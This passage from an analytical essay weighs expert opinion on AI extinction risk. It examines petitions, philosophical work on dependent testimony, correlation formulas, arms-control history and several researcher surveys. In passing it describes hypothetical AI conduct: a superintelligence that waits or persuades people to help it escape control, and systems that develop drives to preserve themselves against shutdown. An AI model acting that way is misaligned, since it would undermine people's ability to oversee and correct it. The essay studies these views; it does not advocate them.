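More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The 92 names on display include about a dozen mathematicians, seven philosophy professors and four law professors, as well as people with opposite views of the risk. Nate Soares runs MIRI, which campaigns against building superintelligence. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Émile Torres is a philosopher who, with Timnit Gebru, coined a hostile name for the ideas behind both camps.

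They could all sign because the statement describes Anthropic's warning without endorsing or disputing it. Someone who thinks talk of losing control is nonsense can still object to a company that profits from such talk. So the statement is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but its signers shouldn't be counted among experts who fear AI catastrophe. Counting them would add little geographical breadth anyway, since going by the positions listed, only one of the 92, a former prime minister of Nepal, is clearly based outside the West.

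### Academics who reject the concern

Some academics who know the technology well think the fear is mistaken. Three of them work at Mila, Bengio's institute, and wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that flawed AI could kill millions of people, for example if a government connected it to nuclear weapons, but they deny that a rogue superintelligence is likely enough to be a global priority.

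Their main argument starts from biology. One species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and greater intelligence does not decide the outcome. They think AI cannot currently wipe us out in any of these ways. People supply its electricity, chips and cables, so a superintelligent system would have reason to keep us alive. It could do without us only if machines ran everything from mining to chip factories, and people would see that coming and have many chances to intervene.

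This is a serious argument, and progress in language models since 2023 doesn't refute it, because mines and power stations still need people. Its weak point is the assumption that people would use their chances to stop. Companies and countries in a race might knowingly take each step towards full automation for fear that somebody else would. An AI system that needs people for now could also wait, or persuade some of them to help.

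Richards and colleagues also compare the concern to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. Like AlgorithmWatch's similar objection, this comparison has little force against someone such as Hinton, who thinks the chance of catastrophe is substantial. Richards and colleagues add that most AI researchers would not want governments to control AI the way they control nuclear technology, and infer that those researchers can't really believe in the danger. That inference was reasonable in 2023 but is harder to defend now that the biggest laboratories have asked for a slower pace.

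Jecker and colleagues, who work mainly in bioethics, take a middle position. They want people to consider extinction alongside harms that are already happening and other threats to humanity, such as drug-resistant infections. One of them, Caesar Atuire, is a Ghanaian philosopher, so people who cite non-Western academics in support of the concern should also cite this more critical view.

Sceptics need the same checks for company ties as experts who are worried about AI. Agüera y Arcas works for Google, and Yann LeCun was working for Meta when he became the best-known sceptic. The evidence of independence is stronger for the three academics from Mila, who have no listed company post and publicly disagreed with the most famous person at their institute.

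## Estimating how many independent opinions a list contains

A signer with no ties to an AI company may still have adopted another signer's opinion. If some of the 15 University of Toronto signers of the 2023 extinction statement signed because their colleague Geoffrey Hinton had, their signatures count as fewer than 15 independent opinions. The same applies if a scientist in Beijing simply trusted one in Berkeley. Philosophers and statisticians have worked out how much to discount opinions that depend on each other, but their methods require facts about the experts that a list doesn't include.

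### Followers who add nothing

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice should choose between experts who disagree, and whether it is safe to side with the larger group. One example is a guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing by hearing it again from a disciple, or from a thousand of them. Likewise, a rumour doesn't become more likely to be true when a fourth person repeats it, if all four got it from the same place and none of them checked.

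Goldman made the argument general by using a likelihood ratio, the same tool as in the earlier worked example about Chinese signatures. Call the claim H and the two experts X and Y. When the evidence is that X and Y both believe H, the ratio is the product of two fractions:

(chance that X believes H if H is true / chance that X believes H if H is false) × (chance that Y agrees with X if H is true / chance that Y agrees with X if H is false)

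A disciple agrees with the guru every time, so both chances in the last fraction are 1, and multiplying by it changes nothing. The fraction is also 1 if Y follows X only 80% of the time, or 40%, but does so just as often when X is wrong as when X is right. In all these cases, Y's agreement adds no evidence for anyone who already knows what X thinks. Goldman calls a follower like Y a "non-discriminating reflector".

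Y therefore adds weight only if Y would have been less likely to agree had X been wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y might have separate access to the facts, like another eyewitness or a scientist who ran a different experiment. Or Y might have heard X's reasons, thought of objections X had missed, and found that those objections failed. A professor in Beijing who learned the argument about loss of control from Hinton can count as extra evidence in this second way, provided the professor looked for flaws in the argument and would have reported any that turned up.

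A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Goldman says that if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, a novice who knew how each group formed its beliefs would have no reason to side with the creationists. On AI, a few sceptics who thought the matter through separately could be stronger evidence than a long petition, and a few worried scientists than a crowd who dismiss the risk because Yann LeCun does.

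### Followers who choose whom to follow

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, by Alves and Posselt, uses his example of people who repeat whatever a particular weather forecaster predicts. They couldn't forecast the weather themselves, but they may have noticed over the years which forecaster is usually right. If several sensible people all rely on the same forecaster, that is a reason to think the forecaster is good, and so a reason to expect a cold day when they all predict one.

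The philosopher Jennifer Lackey made a related reply in 2013. Lackey distinguishes people who parrot a source from people who depend on it "autonomously", meaning they assess its reliability, watch for reasons to doubt it, and compare its claims with what they already believe. An autonomous follower's opinion can add support even if it rests completely on the source. Parroting adds none, but Lackey thinks people who do it aren't forming beliefs rationally and so don't belong among the experts.

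In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett tests these ideas on a student who copies in a logic exam. Beth gets five answers in six right, and Chad, who sits nearby, gives the same answer as Beth. How much Chad's answer adds to Beth's depends on how he arrived at it. The table uses Barnett's figures for Beth's accuracy and for a check that catches half of her mistakes. It assumes that there are only two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and that checking never makes a correct answer wrong.

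| How Chad arrived at Beth's answer | Probability that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| Copied it without checking | 83% |
| Copied it after a check that catches half of Beth's mistakes | 91% |
| Worked it out alone, with the same accuracy as Beth | 96% |

A follower who checks adds some evidence, though less than a person who did the work separately. Coady's weather watchers also add some, because they would probably have dropped a bad forecaster. They seem to meet Goldman's condition, since they are more likely to repeat a true forecast than a false one. Much of the dispute is then about how many real followers are as uncritical as the guru's disciples.

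The weather example fits AI catastrophe poorly, however. People can check yesterday's forecast against yesterday's weather, but nobody has a record of correct predictions about human extinction. A dean at Tsinghua who signs out of trust in Hinton and Yoshua Bengio is vouching for their ability as computer scientists, which is already well established. It is much less clear that the dean can tell who is good at predicting what future machines will do. Another signer who trusts Hinton because of the same Turing Award adds almost no evidence, because everyone already knew about the award.

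### Agreement that one could have predicted

Barnett proposes asking whether you could have predicted the agreement. If knowing how two people form their views would let you predict one's opinion from the other's, the predicted opinion depends completely on the other, and you learn nothing from hearing it.

By this test, the opinions of people who have never met can count as one. In Barnett's example, millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, and one person, Dawn, judges it by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions call a chicken male and Dawn calls it female, each answer is equally likely to be right, because the disagreement is between two equally reliable methods. The millions' opinions would count as one even if each person had discovered the strut method independently. Two AI researchers who extrapolate the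 same curve of improving test scores are in much the same position, whether or not they know each other.

An opinion isn't valuable just because it is unpredictable, either. Barnett imagines a student who rolls a die, writes the opposite of Beth's answer if it comes up six, and copies her answer otherwise. The student sometimes disagrees with Beth, but only because of the die. If professors signed a warning whenever a respected colleague forwarded it and they had a free minute, their signatures would vary in the same uninformative way, since some would be missing only because the professors were busy.

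Agreement alone is not evidence of copying, because competent people often agree by both being right. If Beth and Chad each answer five out of six questions correctly, they will agree on at least two-thirds of them, even if they never confer. Barnett therefore defines complete independence separately for cases where the claim is true and cases where it is false. In each case, learning whether Beth believes the claim must not change the probability that Chad believes it.

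A reader can apply the prediction test to warnings about AI without mathematics. Someone who accepts an invitation to an IDAIS meeting will probably sign its statement, so the signature adds little evidence once we know they accepted. Bengio's change of mind in 2023 is stronger evidence because he had been unconcerned for years, which made it harder to predict. LeCun's signature would have been stronger evidence than several hundred others because it would have been so unexpected.

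Coady thinks Goldman's principle points towards a real danger, and explains it using economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people choose one after another and see the earlier choices but not the reasons for them. Suppose each person deciding whether to sign a warning has private evidence about it that is right more often than not. If the first two people sign, the third may sensibly sign too, even with private evidence against the warning, because two choices outweigh one piece of evidence. The fourth person learns nothing from the third's signature and is in the same position. Hundreds of people could then reasonably sign because of what the first two knew.

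Petitions make cascades worse, because people can see who signed before them but not who declined. Just under half of the 689 names on the extinction statement were added after its launch, when anyone could see that Hinton and Bengio had signed. Some of the later signers had surely thought about the subject for years, but a late signature is, on average, weaker evidence than an early one.

### The effective number of opinions

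Statisticians have a formula for how much a group of partly dependent opinions is worth. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources together give only as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, that number is

effective number of opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of people, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. When r is 0, knowing one person's error doesn't help predict another's, and when r is 1, they all make the same error every time. The formula assumes that everybody is equally accurate and that r is the same for every pair.

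Twenty opinions with a correlation of 0.5 give

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 20 / 10.5 = 1.9

Twenty people's opinions therefore count as slightly fewer than two independent opinions. Adding more people of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number of independent opinions can't exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

Suppose the twenty people form two groups of ten, say one Western and one Chinese, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each group and a lower one between them. The effective number is the number of people squared, divided by the sum of all the correlations, counting each pair in both directions and each person's correlation with themselves as 1. If the correlation between the groups is 0.1, the sum is 20 for the people themselves, plus 90 for the pairs inside the groups (180 × 0.5), plus 20 for the pairs across them (200 × 0.1).

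400 / (20 + 90 + 20) = 3.1

If the correlation between the groups is 0.4, the last part rises from 20 to 80, and the answer falls to 2.1.

| Twenty opinions | Correlation inside a group | Correlation between groups | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 0.5 | – | 1.9 |
| Two groups of ten | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Two groups of ten | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Two groups of ten | 0.5 | 0 | 3.6 |

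A broader list is therefore stronger evidence only to the extent that the groups on it reached their views separately. Two groups on opposite sides of the Pacific that learned the subject from the same books count as little more than one independent opinion.

A small group can add substantially to a list's evidence if its members formed their views largely independently of the other signers. The extinction statement has nine China-based signers and 680 others. If the correlation inside each group is again 0.5, the 680 alone are worth 2.0 independent opinions, and nine more people like them would leave that figure unchanged to one decimal place. If the correlation between the two groups is 0.1, adding the nine China-based signers raises the total to 3.2, an increase of more than half, provided that the reader weighs the groups against each other instead of averaging all the names together.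 If the correlation between the groups is 0.4, the total rises only to 2.2.

All these correlations are invented, and nobody seems to have measured them for experts on AI catastrophe. Measuring them would require the same experts to answer many questions whose answers later became known. Researchers could do that with predictions about next year's models, but not with extinction, which can happen only once. And experts who make similar mistakes about test scores might make different ones about loss of control.

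The correlations found in other fields are mostly higher than 0.5. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu describe thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine whose forecasts of its advertising page sales had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies they cite found 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. At a correlation of 0.8, twenty opinions would be worth only 1.2 independent ones. But it would be a mistake to put these figures straight into the formula, which needs the correlation between forecasters' errors. Two good forecasters' answers can be closely correlated because both follow the truth.

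The formula also can't correct for a list that includes only people who are concerned. If the effective number is three, the equivalent of ten independent experts may have examined the danger, with only the three who found it serious appearing on the list.

### Correlation from shared evidence

Whether a low effective number supports the privilege charge depends on why the experts' errors are correlated. The cause can be similar incomes and friends or dependence on the same donors, but it can also be that everyone is looking at the same facts. In Broomell and Budescu's mathematical model, overlap in the information available to experts is a central influence on how strongly their judgements agree.

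AI researchers in Beijing and Boston read the same papers and can test many of the same systems. If those systems are misleading, for example because today's language models say little about what will come after them, researchers in both cities will make the same mistake. This shared error lowers the effective number of independent opinions, but it has nothing to do with privilege, since a poor and obscure researcher with the same data would probably make it too. To support the explanation reading, a critic has to show that the experts share a social position in particular, and that it shapes their conclusion.

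Broomell and Budescu also report Robin Hogarth's result that adding someone whose judgements differ from the group's can improve a panel more than adding the most accurate individual available. A control engineer in Nairobi who has not read Nick Bostrom might therefore improve a panel more than another famous professor of machine learning would. The engineer still has to know something relevant, since random guesses are also uncorrelated with expert opinion.

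A group's reliability depends on more than independence. Wright's *The Value of Independence between Experts* (2024) separates two meanings of independence: deciding for oneself and having a different perspective. Ten identical experts who decide for themselves are like one person checking the same evidence ten times. Experts with different knowledge may do better by talking to one another, because each can rule out possibilities that the others could not. They may then agree more often because they have learned from each other.

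Days of discussion at IDAIS make the participants' opinions more dependent, which lowers the formula's estimate of how many independent opinions they represent. If Chinese and Western scientists used the time to criticize each other's arguments, their conclusions may be better than the ones they arrived with. But Wright also notes that experts on consensus-seeking committees can feel pressure to give in to their colleagues. The published IDAIS statements don't record who gave in, so an outsider can't tell whether the participants agreed because of better arguments or because of pressure.

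### Signs of separate origin

Without measured correlations, a reader can only look for signs that two groups became concerned independently. Four of these signs are fairly easy to observe, but each can be misleading.

The simplest evidence that an opinion is independent is earlier publication, as with the Chinese papers on dangerous general AI from before 2023. But an early date rules out only later sources, and some of those papers came after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and may have drawn on it. Even people who work separately can share a source. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each worked out natural selection on their own, yet both said that reading Thomas Malthus on population had helped them. Early papers are also easy to overvalue, because someone who searches thousands of articles for a warning will probably find one, whether or not it influenced anyone who signed later.

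Different arguments are better evidence of independence, especially if a flaw in one wouldn't undermine the other. For example, Hinton worries that digital systems can pool what they learn, while Zeng Yi worries that people will misjudge machines that don't understand them. However, people often look for reasons after they have made up their minds, so a scientist could adopt a friend's conclusion and then think of an original argument for it. Identical arguments don't prove copying either, because many people may think of the same good argument.

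Different evidence is the strongest of the four signs. If two groups run their own experiments on their own systems, a mistake in one laboratory doesn't spoil the other's results. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of 18 large models could count as such evidence. But laboratories often borrow one another's test designs, and a badly designed test will give the same wrong answer everywhere, like the chicken method. Alarming results may also be more likely to be published than dull ones, in China as much as in California.

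Disagreement about remedies, such as Fu Ying and Bengio's over open-source models, is some evidence that people are thinking for themselves. But two people can borrow the same diagnosis and each recommend whatever suits their country or employer. Disagreement about how a catastrophe would happen is stronger evidence, because national interest is less likely to explain it.

Outsiders can make only limited use of any such checklist. *No trespassing! Abandoning the novice/expert problem* argues that criteria like Goldman's are useful but take real expertise to apply in any depth. For example, deciding whether a Chinese paper from 2021 makes a new argument or restates Bostrom's requires reading both and knowing the field. Publication dates are the easiest sign of independence for a novice to check, but also the weakest.

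### How arms control spread

Nuclear arms control is a useful historical comparison because scientists on both sides of the Cold War came to share an idea, and historians have studied how it spread. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, American strategists and scientists argued that two enemies could make war less likely by limiting their weapons together, without disarming and without trusting each other. One less obvious conclusion was that missile defences could be dangerous, since the other side would build more missiles to get through them.

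Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) traces how this idea passed from American experts to the US government and then to Soviet experts. Adler calls the Americans an epistemic community, a political science term for experts who share a policy aim and advise governments. The superpowers had no nuclear war between them to learn from, so their leaders' expectations depended on the experts' theories and abstract models. People who warn about AI catastrophe similarly have no past case to correct them if their models are wrong.

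The political scientist Matthew Evangelista studied the meetings through which Soviet and Western scientists influenced each other, especially the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957. When the Americans made the case against missile defence to Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, he rejected it because he thought defending one's people could hardly cause an arms race. Five years later the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited such defences.

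By Goldman's test, the Soviet scientists' agreement was stronger evidence than another American signature, because they had their own knowledge of Soviet weapons and took up an argument that their government had at first resisted. But the Soviet Union also had reasons to sign the treaty even if the argument was wrong. Missile defences were expensive, and the Americans might have built better ones.

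The idea that missile defenses make nuclear war more likely spread through an elite network, but that did not settle whether it was sound. Ronald Reagan argued in 1983 that a country should be able to shoot down missiles instead of relying on the threat of retaliation, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. No nuclear war happened while the treaty was in force, which is consistent with the theory, but fear of retaliation might have kept the peace without the treaty. Strategists still disagree, and they argue about incentives and technology, not about how many Soviet physicists were persuaded.

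Power also affected which ideas spread. In Adler's account, governments first selected certain ideas, which then lasted and passed to other countries. Adler and Haas (1992), in *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa*, the Spanish version of their essay, add that international cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support practices that such experts helped to create. An idea can therefore become common among experts in many countries partly because governments found it useful. The idea of losing control of AI could spread in the same way now that Xi Jinping has started to mention it.

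Adler also found that the arms control community was several factions that had joined forces against common rivals. People in a single network can disagree a good deal and still share the beliefs that matter, which is a reason to be cautious about treating disagreement over remedies as a sign that opinions have separate origins.

Some people who worry about AI have taken the arms controllers as a model. *The emergence of cooperation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that borrows Adler's title, describes them as similar in many ways to the effective altruism community and concludes that experts can influence powerful institutions "through strategic action". Trying to persuade governments is legitimate, but if a network sets out to spread an idea among eminent people abroad and succeeds, their agreement partly reflects the network's skill.

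The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited because people still dispute whether the danger from AI exists. Both superpowers knew what a nuclear weapon does to a city, and the experts were arguing about how to prevent a war. Rivals can benefit from agreeing on a remedy even if their theory is imperfect, because it lets them cooperate. But their agreement that a danger exists is evidence only if they had some way of finding out whether it does.

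Adler himself signed the 2023 extinction statement. He is a political scientist at the University of Toronto, so he may have picked up the idea from colleagues, a process he spent years studying. He may equally have examined the argument more carefully than most, because he knows how readily experts adopt one another's theories.

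## Comparing signatures with surveys and balanced panels

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a public Harvard University event about existential risk from AI. Before the event, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at between 40 and 60%. AI researchers gave a median of 5% when asked nearly the same question in October 2023. Differences in expertise, a small change in wording and two years of fast progress in AI must explain some of the gap. But people who attend an event about extinction are also unusually likely to worry about it, and people who sign a warning are presumably even more likely to.

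A survey reduces this problem because the researchers choose whom to ask. They start from a defined population, such as everyone who published at certain conferences in a certain year, and record how many people they invited and how many replied. People who think the danger is nonsense can say so. A survey can therefore show what share of respondents are concerned, which a list of signers can't, although a low response rate can still leave concerned people overrepresented.

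### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, which questioned machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the last two rounds. In October 2023 the group emailed people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues. Of the 18,459 with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered. The AI Impacts blog showed no newer round in January 2026, so these results reflect past opinion.

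Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, at random.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes that outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause that outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

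Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be a more likely cause than AI in general. Yet the people who were asked about control gave the higher median. Different people answered each question, so they weren't contradicting themselves, but the result shows how much wording can matter. It also shows that a small change in the answers can move the median a lot, because most people answer in round numbers. A shift of four percentage points in the last column was enough to double the median from 5% to 10%.

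The breakdown by region is the most useful result for assessing the charge that this concern reflects privilege. The median estimate of the probability of extinction was 10% among people who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in North America or Europe. If a Western upbringing produced the worry, the Asian figure should have been lower.

The difference between 5% and 10% may reflect only a small difference in opinion, for the reason just given, so it is weak evidence that Asian researchers worry more, but they don't seem to worry less. The survey recorded where people studied, and many of the Asian graduates now work in the West. A critic who blames the culture of American laboratories could argue that these graduates picked up the concern there. "Asia" also combines China with India, Japan and South Korea, so the result isn't an estimate for China.

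Seniority made little difference either. Of all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if AI ever outperforms people at every task. The figure was 56% among those with more than 10,000 citations and 48% among those with twenty years or more in their field. LeCun is therefore far from alone among senior researchers. The share of eminent computer scientists assumed to be concerned in the earlier worked example, eight in ten, looks too high given these figures.

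Academics and company researchers both gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction. This counts against the idea that company pay either produces or suppresses the fear.

Many more experts signed statements of concern in 2023, but between the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds the typical machine-learning researcher became slightly less worried, by one measure. In summer 2022, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. By October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, the share had fallen to 38%. The later round covered more conferences, but respondents from the two original conferences had very similar views to the rest.

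Support for addressing the risks held up better. In 2023, 70% of respondents thought society should give more priority to AI safety research, up from 49% in 2016. Stuart Russell worries that an advanced system would give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. A majority also considered this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but most did not think working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems.

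### Timelines in Asia and North America

People sometimes cite a result from the first round as evidence that Asian researchers take advanced AI more seriously. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed authors from two machine-learning conferences and got 352 replies (21%). They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave this a 50% chance of happening within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. For China and the United States alone, the medians were 28 and 76 years.

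A forecast of when such machines will arrive isn't an estimate of how dangerous they will be. The chance of a catastrophe by a certain date depends on both:

chance of catastrophe = chance that the technology arrives × chance that it then goes catastrophically wrong

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one researcher puts the chance of advanced AI arriving by 2050 at 90% and the chance of disaster after that at 2%, while another puts them at 30% and 20%. The researcher with the shorter timeline sees a 1.8% risk, and the other sees a 6% risk.

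Asian-educated respondents in 2023 again expected the technology about 11 years sooner. They were also more hopeful, giving a median probability of 15% to an "extremely good" outcome, compared with 10% for North Americans. Both groups gave a median of 5% to an extremely bad outcome. Asian-educated respondents gave a higher median risk only on the separate question about extinction. The surveys measure timelines and fear separately, so quoting the regional gap in timelines as a gap in fear confuses the two.

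### Asking for the biggest worry

A team at University College London thought that asking researchers for probabilities was the wrong approach. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, describes their survey, first reported in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). In summer 2024, they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to a large preprint archive since 2020. They analysed 4,260 responses, equal to 4.3% of the people invited. Their stated response rate of 7.6% matches the share who started the questionnaire.

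The respondents worked in 92 countries, led by the United States with 25%, Britain with 11% and China with 8%. About 17% worked in low- and middle-income countries, mostly in China and India. They were spread much more widely than the signatories of the extinction statement, though the questionnaire was only in English.

The key question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", was open-ended. The team sorted 3,718 answers into about fifty categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Only 3.4% of answers mentioned existential risk.

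That figure depends partly on how the team defined its categories. The team counted alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1%) separately from existential risk. Adding them to existential risk gives 12%, but the true share is probably lower because one answer could count in up to three categories. Some answers about malicious use may also have concerned weapons that could kill millions. Even on a generous count, though, nearly nine in ten researchers named something other than losing control of AI.

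Karanam asks in a paper's title, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, and answers "Our survey suggests not", but the survey doesn't show that. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of a flood of fake news at 99% could well name the fake news rather than extinction, and would still be concerned about extinction. The AI Impacts respondents had much the same priorities. When Grace and colleagues asked them how much concern various scenarios deserved, the spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

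The AI Impacts question has the opposite weakness, because respondents have to put a number on something they may rarely think about. Only 10% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. A researcher who answers "5" without having thought much about the subject may mean little more than that the idea isn't absurd.

The two surveys are more consistent than their headlines suggest. Many AI researchers accept, when asked, that AI could cause extinction, but few regard it as their main worry. The signers of the extinction statement therefore seem to differ from their colleagues more in how much attention they give extinction than in whether they think it possible. This helps critics who favour the agenda reading, because researchers answering in their own words mostly wrote about harms that are already happening or close.

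One small result also supports standpoint theory. Of the women who responded, 8% named bias as their greatest worry, twice the share among men.

O'Donovan and colleagues don't break the worries down by country, which makes their results less useful for assessing the breadth reply. Even with that breakdown, the comparison would be rough, because only about 300 respondents worked in China and, if they were typical, about ten of them would have named existential risk.

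### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports on a survey emailed to 1,090 people, of whom 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of the people contacted had published at NeurIPS, but the pool also included PhD students, LinkedIn contacts and fellows of the AI safety programme that funded the study.

The answers fell into two clusters. The first group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always turn them off. The second expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought researchers should take catastrophic risks seriously.

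Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention. A supporter and a critic of the breadth reply could therefore each quote the same survey accurately.

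Many respondents didn't know the literature on AI safety. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the argument that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek certain things, such as their own survival, that help with almost any goal. People who knew such ideas were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

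Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the arguments. A critic could equally say that the literature draws people into a way of thinking, or that worried people choose to read it. The link is also fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings, which could have separated these explanations, but no reading clearly changed people's minds. One short passage is a poor substitute for years in a discipline, so the question remains open.

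### A survey in China

Zeng Yi, the IDAIS signer who later warned the UN Security Council about extinction, ran a survey in China before ChatGPT existed. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports 1,032 valid responses, collected between May and July 2021. In the survey, "strong AI" meant a system that equals or surpasses people in every aspect of intelligence.

About 68% of the participants thought strong AI would pose an existential risk to humanity, and 77% thought people should develop it. If nearly everyone answered both questions, at least 45% held both views. Roughly 69% believed strong AI could live in harmony with people. When participants described the risks in their own words, they most often mentioned a system that people could not control. Others wrote about unemployment, the gap between rich and poor, and machines enslaving or replacing humans.

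Like the earlier Chinese papers on dangerous general AI, these answers predate the Western letters of 2023. They also show that people can worry about AI without wanting to stop its development. Most of these people would probably have rejected a ban on superintelligence, though a Western reader may infer support for one from the two-thirds of the Chinese sample who saw an existential risk.

Only 29% of the participants were AI scholars or worked in AI development. The rest came from other sciences, the humanities and other occupations, and they were more likely than the AI specialists to see an existential risk. This counts against the idea that fear of AI comes from an inflated sense of one's own field, which would make the specialists the most afraid. The survey also included 63 people with honours from Chinese scientific bodies. Of those who answered the question, 72% saw an existential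 risk, slightly more than in the whole sample.

The weakness of this survey is its recruitment. Zeng and Sun published the questionnaire openly and shared it through friends and the social network WeChat, so nobody knows how many people saw it and ignored it. Petitions have the same problem, although this survey also let people say no. The risk question also had no scale, so someone who thought the danger was tiny could still have said yes. The 68% figure is good evidence that the worry was familiar in these circles in 2021, but it isn't an estimate for Chinese scientists in general.

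### Response bias and other objections

| Survey | Who could answer | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 352 | 21% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 | 15% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI preprints | 4,260 | 7.6%, or 4.3% for the responses analysed |
| Field | Mostly NeurIPS authors | 111 | About 10% |
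| Zeng and Sun | Anyone who saw the link | 1,032 | Unknown |

In every survey whose response rate is known, most of the people invited did not reply, and their opinions may differ from those of the people who did. The 2023 AI Impacts round had a response rate of 15%, and 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. The true share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 7%, if none of the nonrespondents agreed, to 92%, if all of them did.

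Nobody believes either extreme, and a milder assumption is more informative. Suppose that worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as the others. If p is the true share of worried researchers, their share among the replies is

2p / (2p + 1 − p) = 0.47

which gives p = 0.31. Even with a bias that strong, nearly a third of the field would put the risk at 10% or more. No similar calculation is possible for a petition.

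To reduce this bias, Grace and colleagues described the topic in their invitations only as the future of AI progress, and paid $50 for a survey that took about 15 minutes. They also looked up a sample of the people who hadn't replied. Researchers in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. People in industry were also under-represented.

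Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't answer her invitation to the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she suggests that such surveys attract junior people, who get less email, and people keen to make their voices heard. The citation figures show that she was right about junior people, but this probably didn't affect the result much, since senior respondents gave similar answers. Mitchell also objected that the survey left out AI ethics conferences. That objection is stronger, because the people who present there study the harms that critics say the catastrophe debate ignores.

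Framing is a more serious problem than response bias. Respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task in 17 years when the AI Impacts team fixed the probability and asked for a year, but in 34 years when the team fixed the year and asked for a probability. They also expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. In another study, members of the public gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they first saw examples of unlikely events.

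Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents are not accurate forecasters on many of these questions, but argue that AI researchers still know more than most people about where the technology is going, and that averages of many rough guesses can be useful. They deliberately varied the wording of questions to see how it affected the answers, and found that answers about extinction changed less than answers about dates. These are fair reasons to use the survey to find out whether researchers take the risk seriously, but they do little to justify quoting 5% as a measure of the danger.

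The scenarios are also vague. "Severe disempowerment" could mean rule by machines or by a dictator with highly effective surveillance. The answers to the extinction questions were close to those about "extremely bad" outcomes, which Grace and colleagues take as a sign that most respondents had extinction or something like it in mind. The similar numbers don't prove this, because people could give 5% to several different outcomes.

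Both large surveys came from teams with their own views on AI risk. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the AI Impacts work, as they did for the IDAIS meetings, and co-author Jan Brauner had helped to write the extinction statement. O'Donovan and colleagues object that an organisation interested in existential risk asked about existential risk, and treated its respondents as if they could see the future. But they themselves expected researchers to be more uncertain than public figures, and they ended by urging policymakers to concentrate on present concerns "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Each team asked the question that suited its own view of the field, so the two surveys are best read together.

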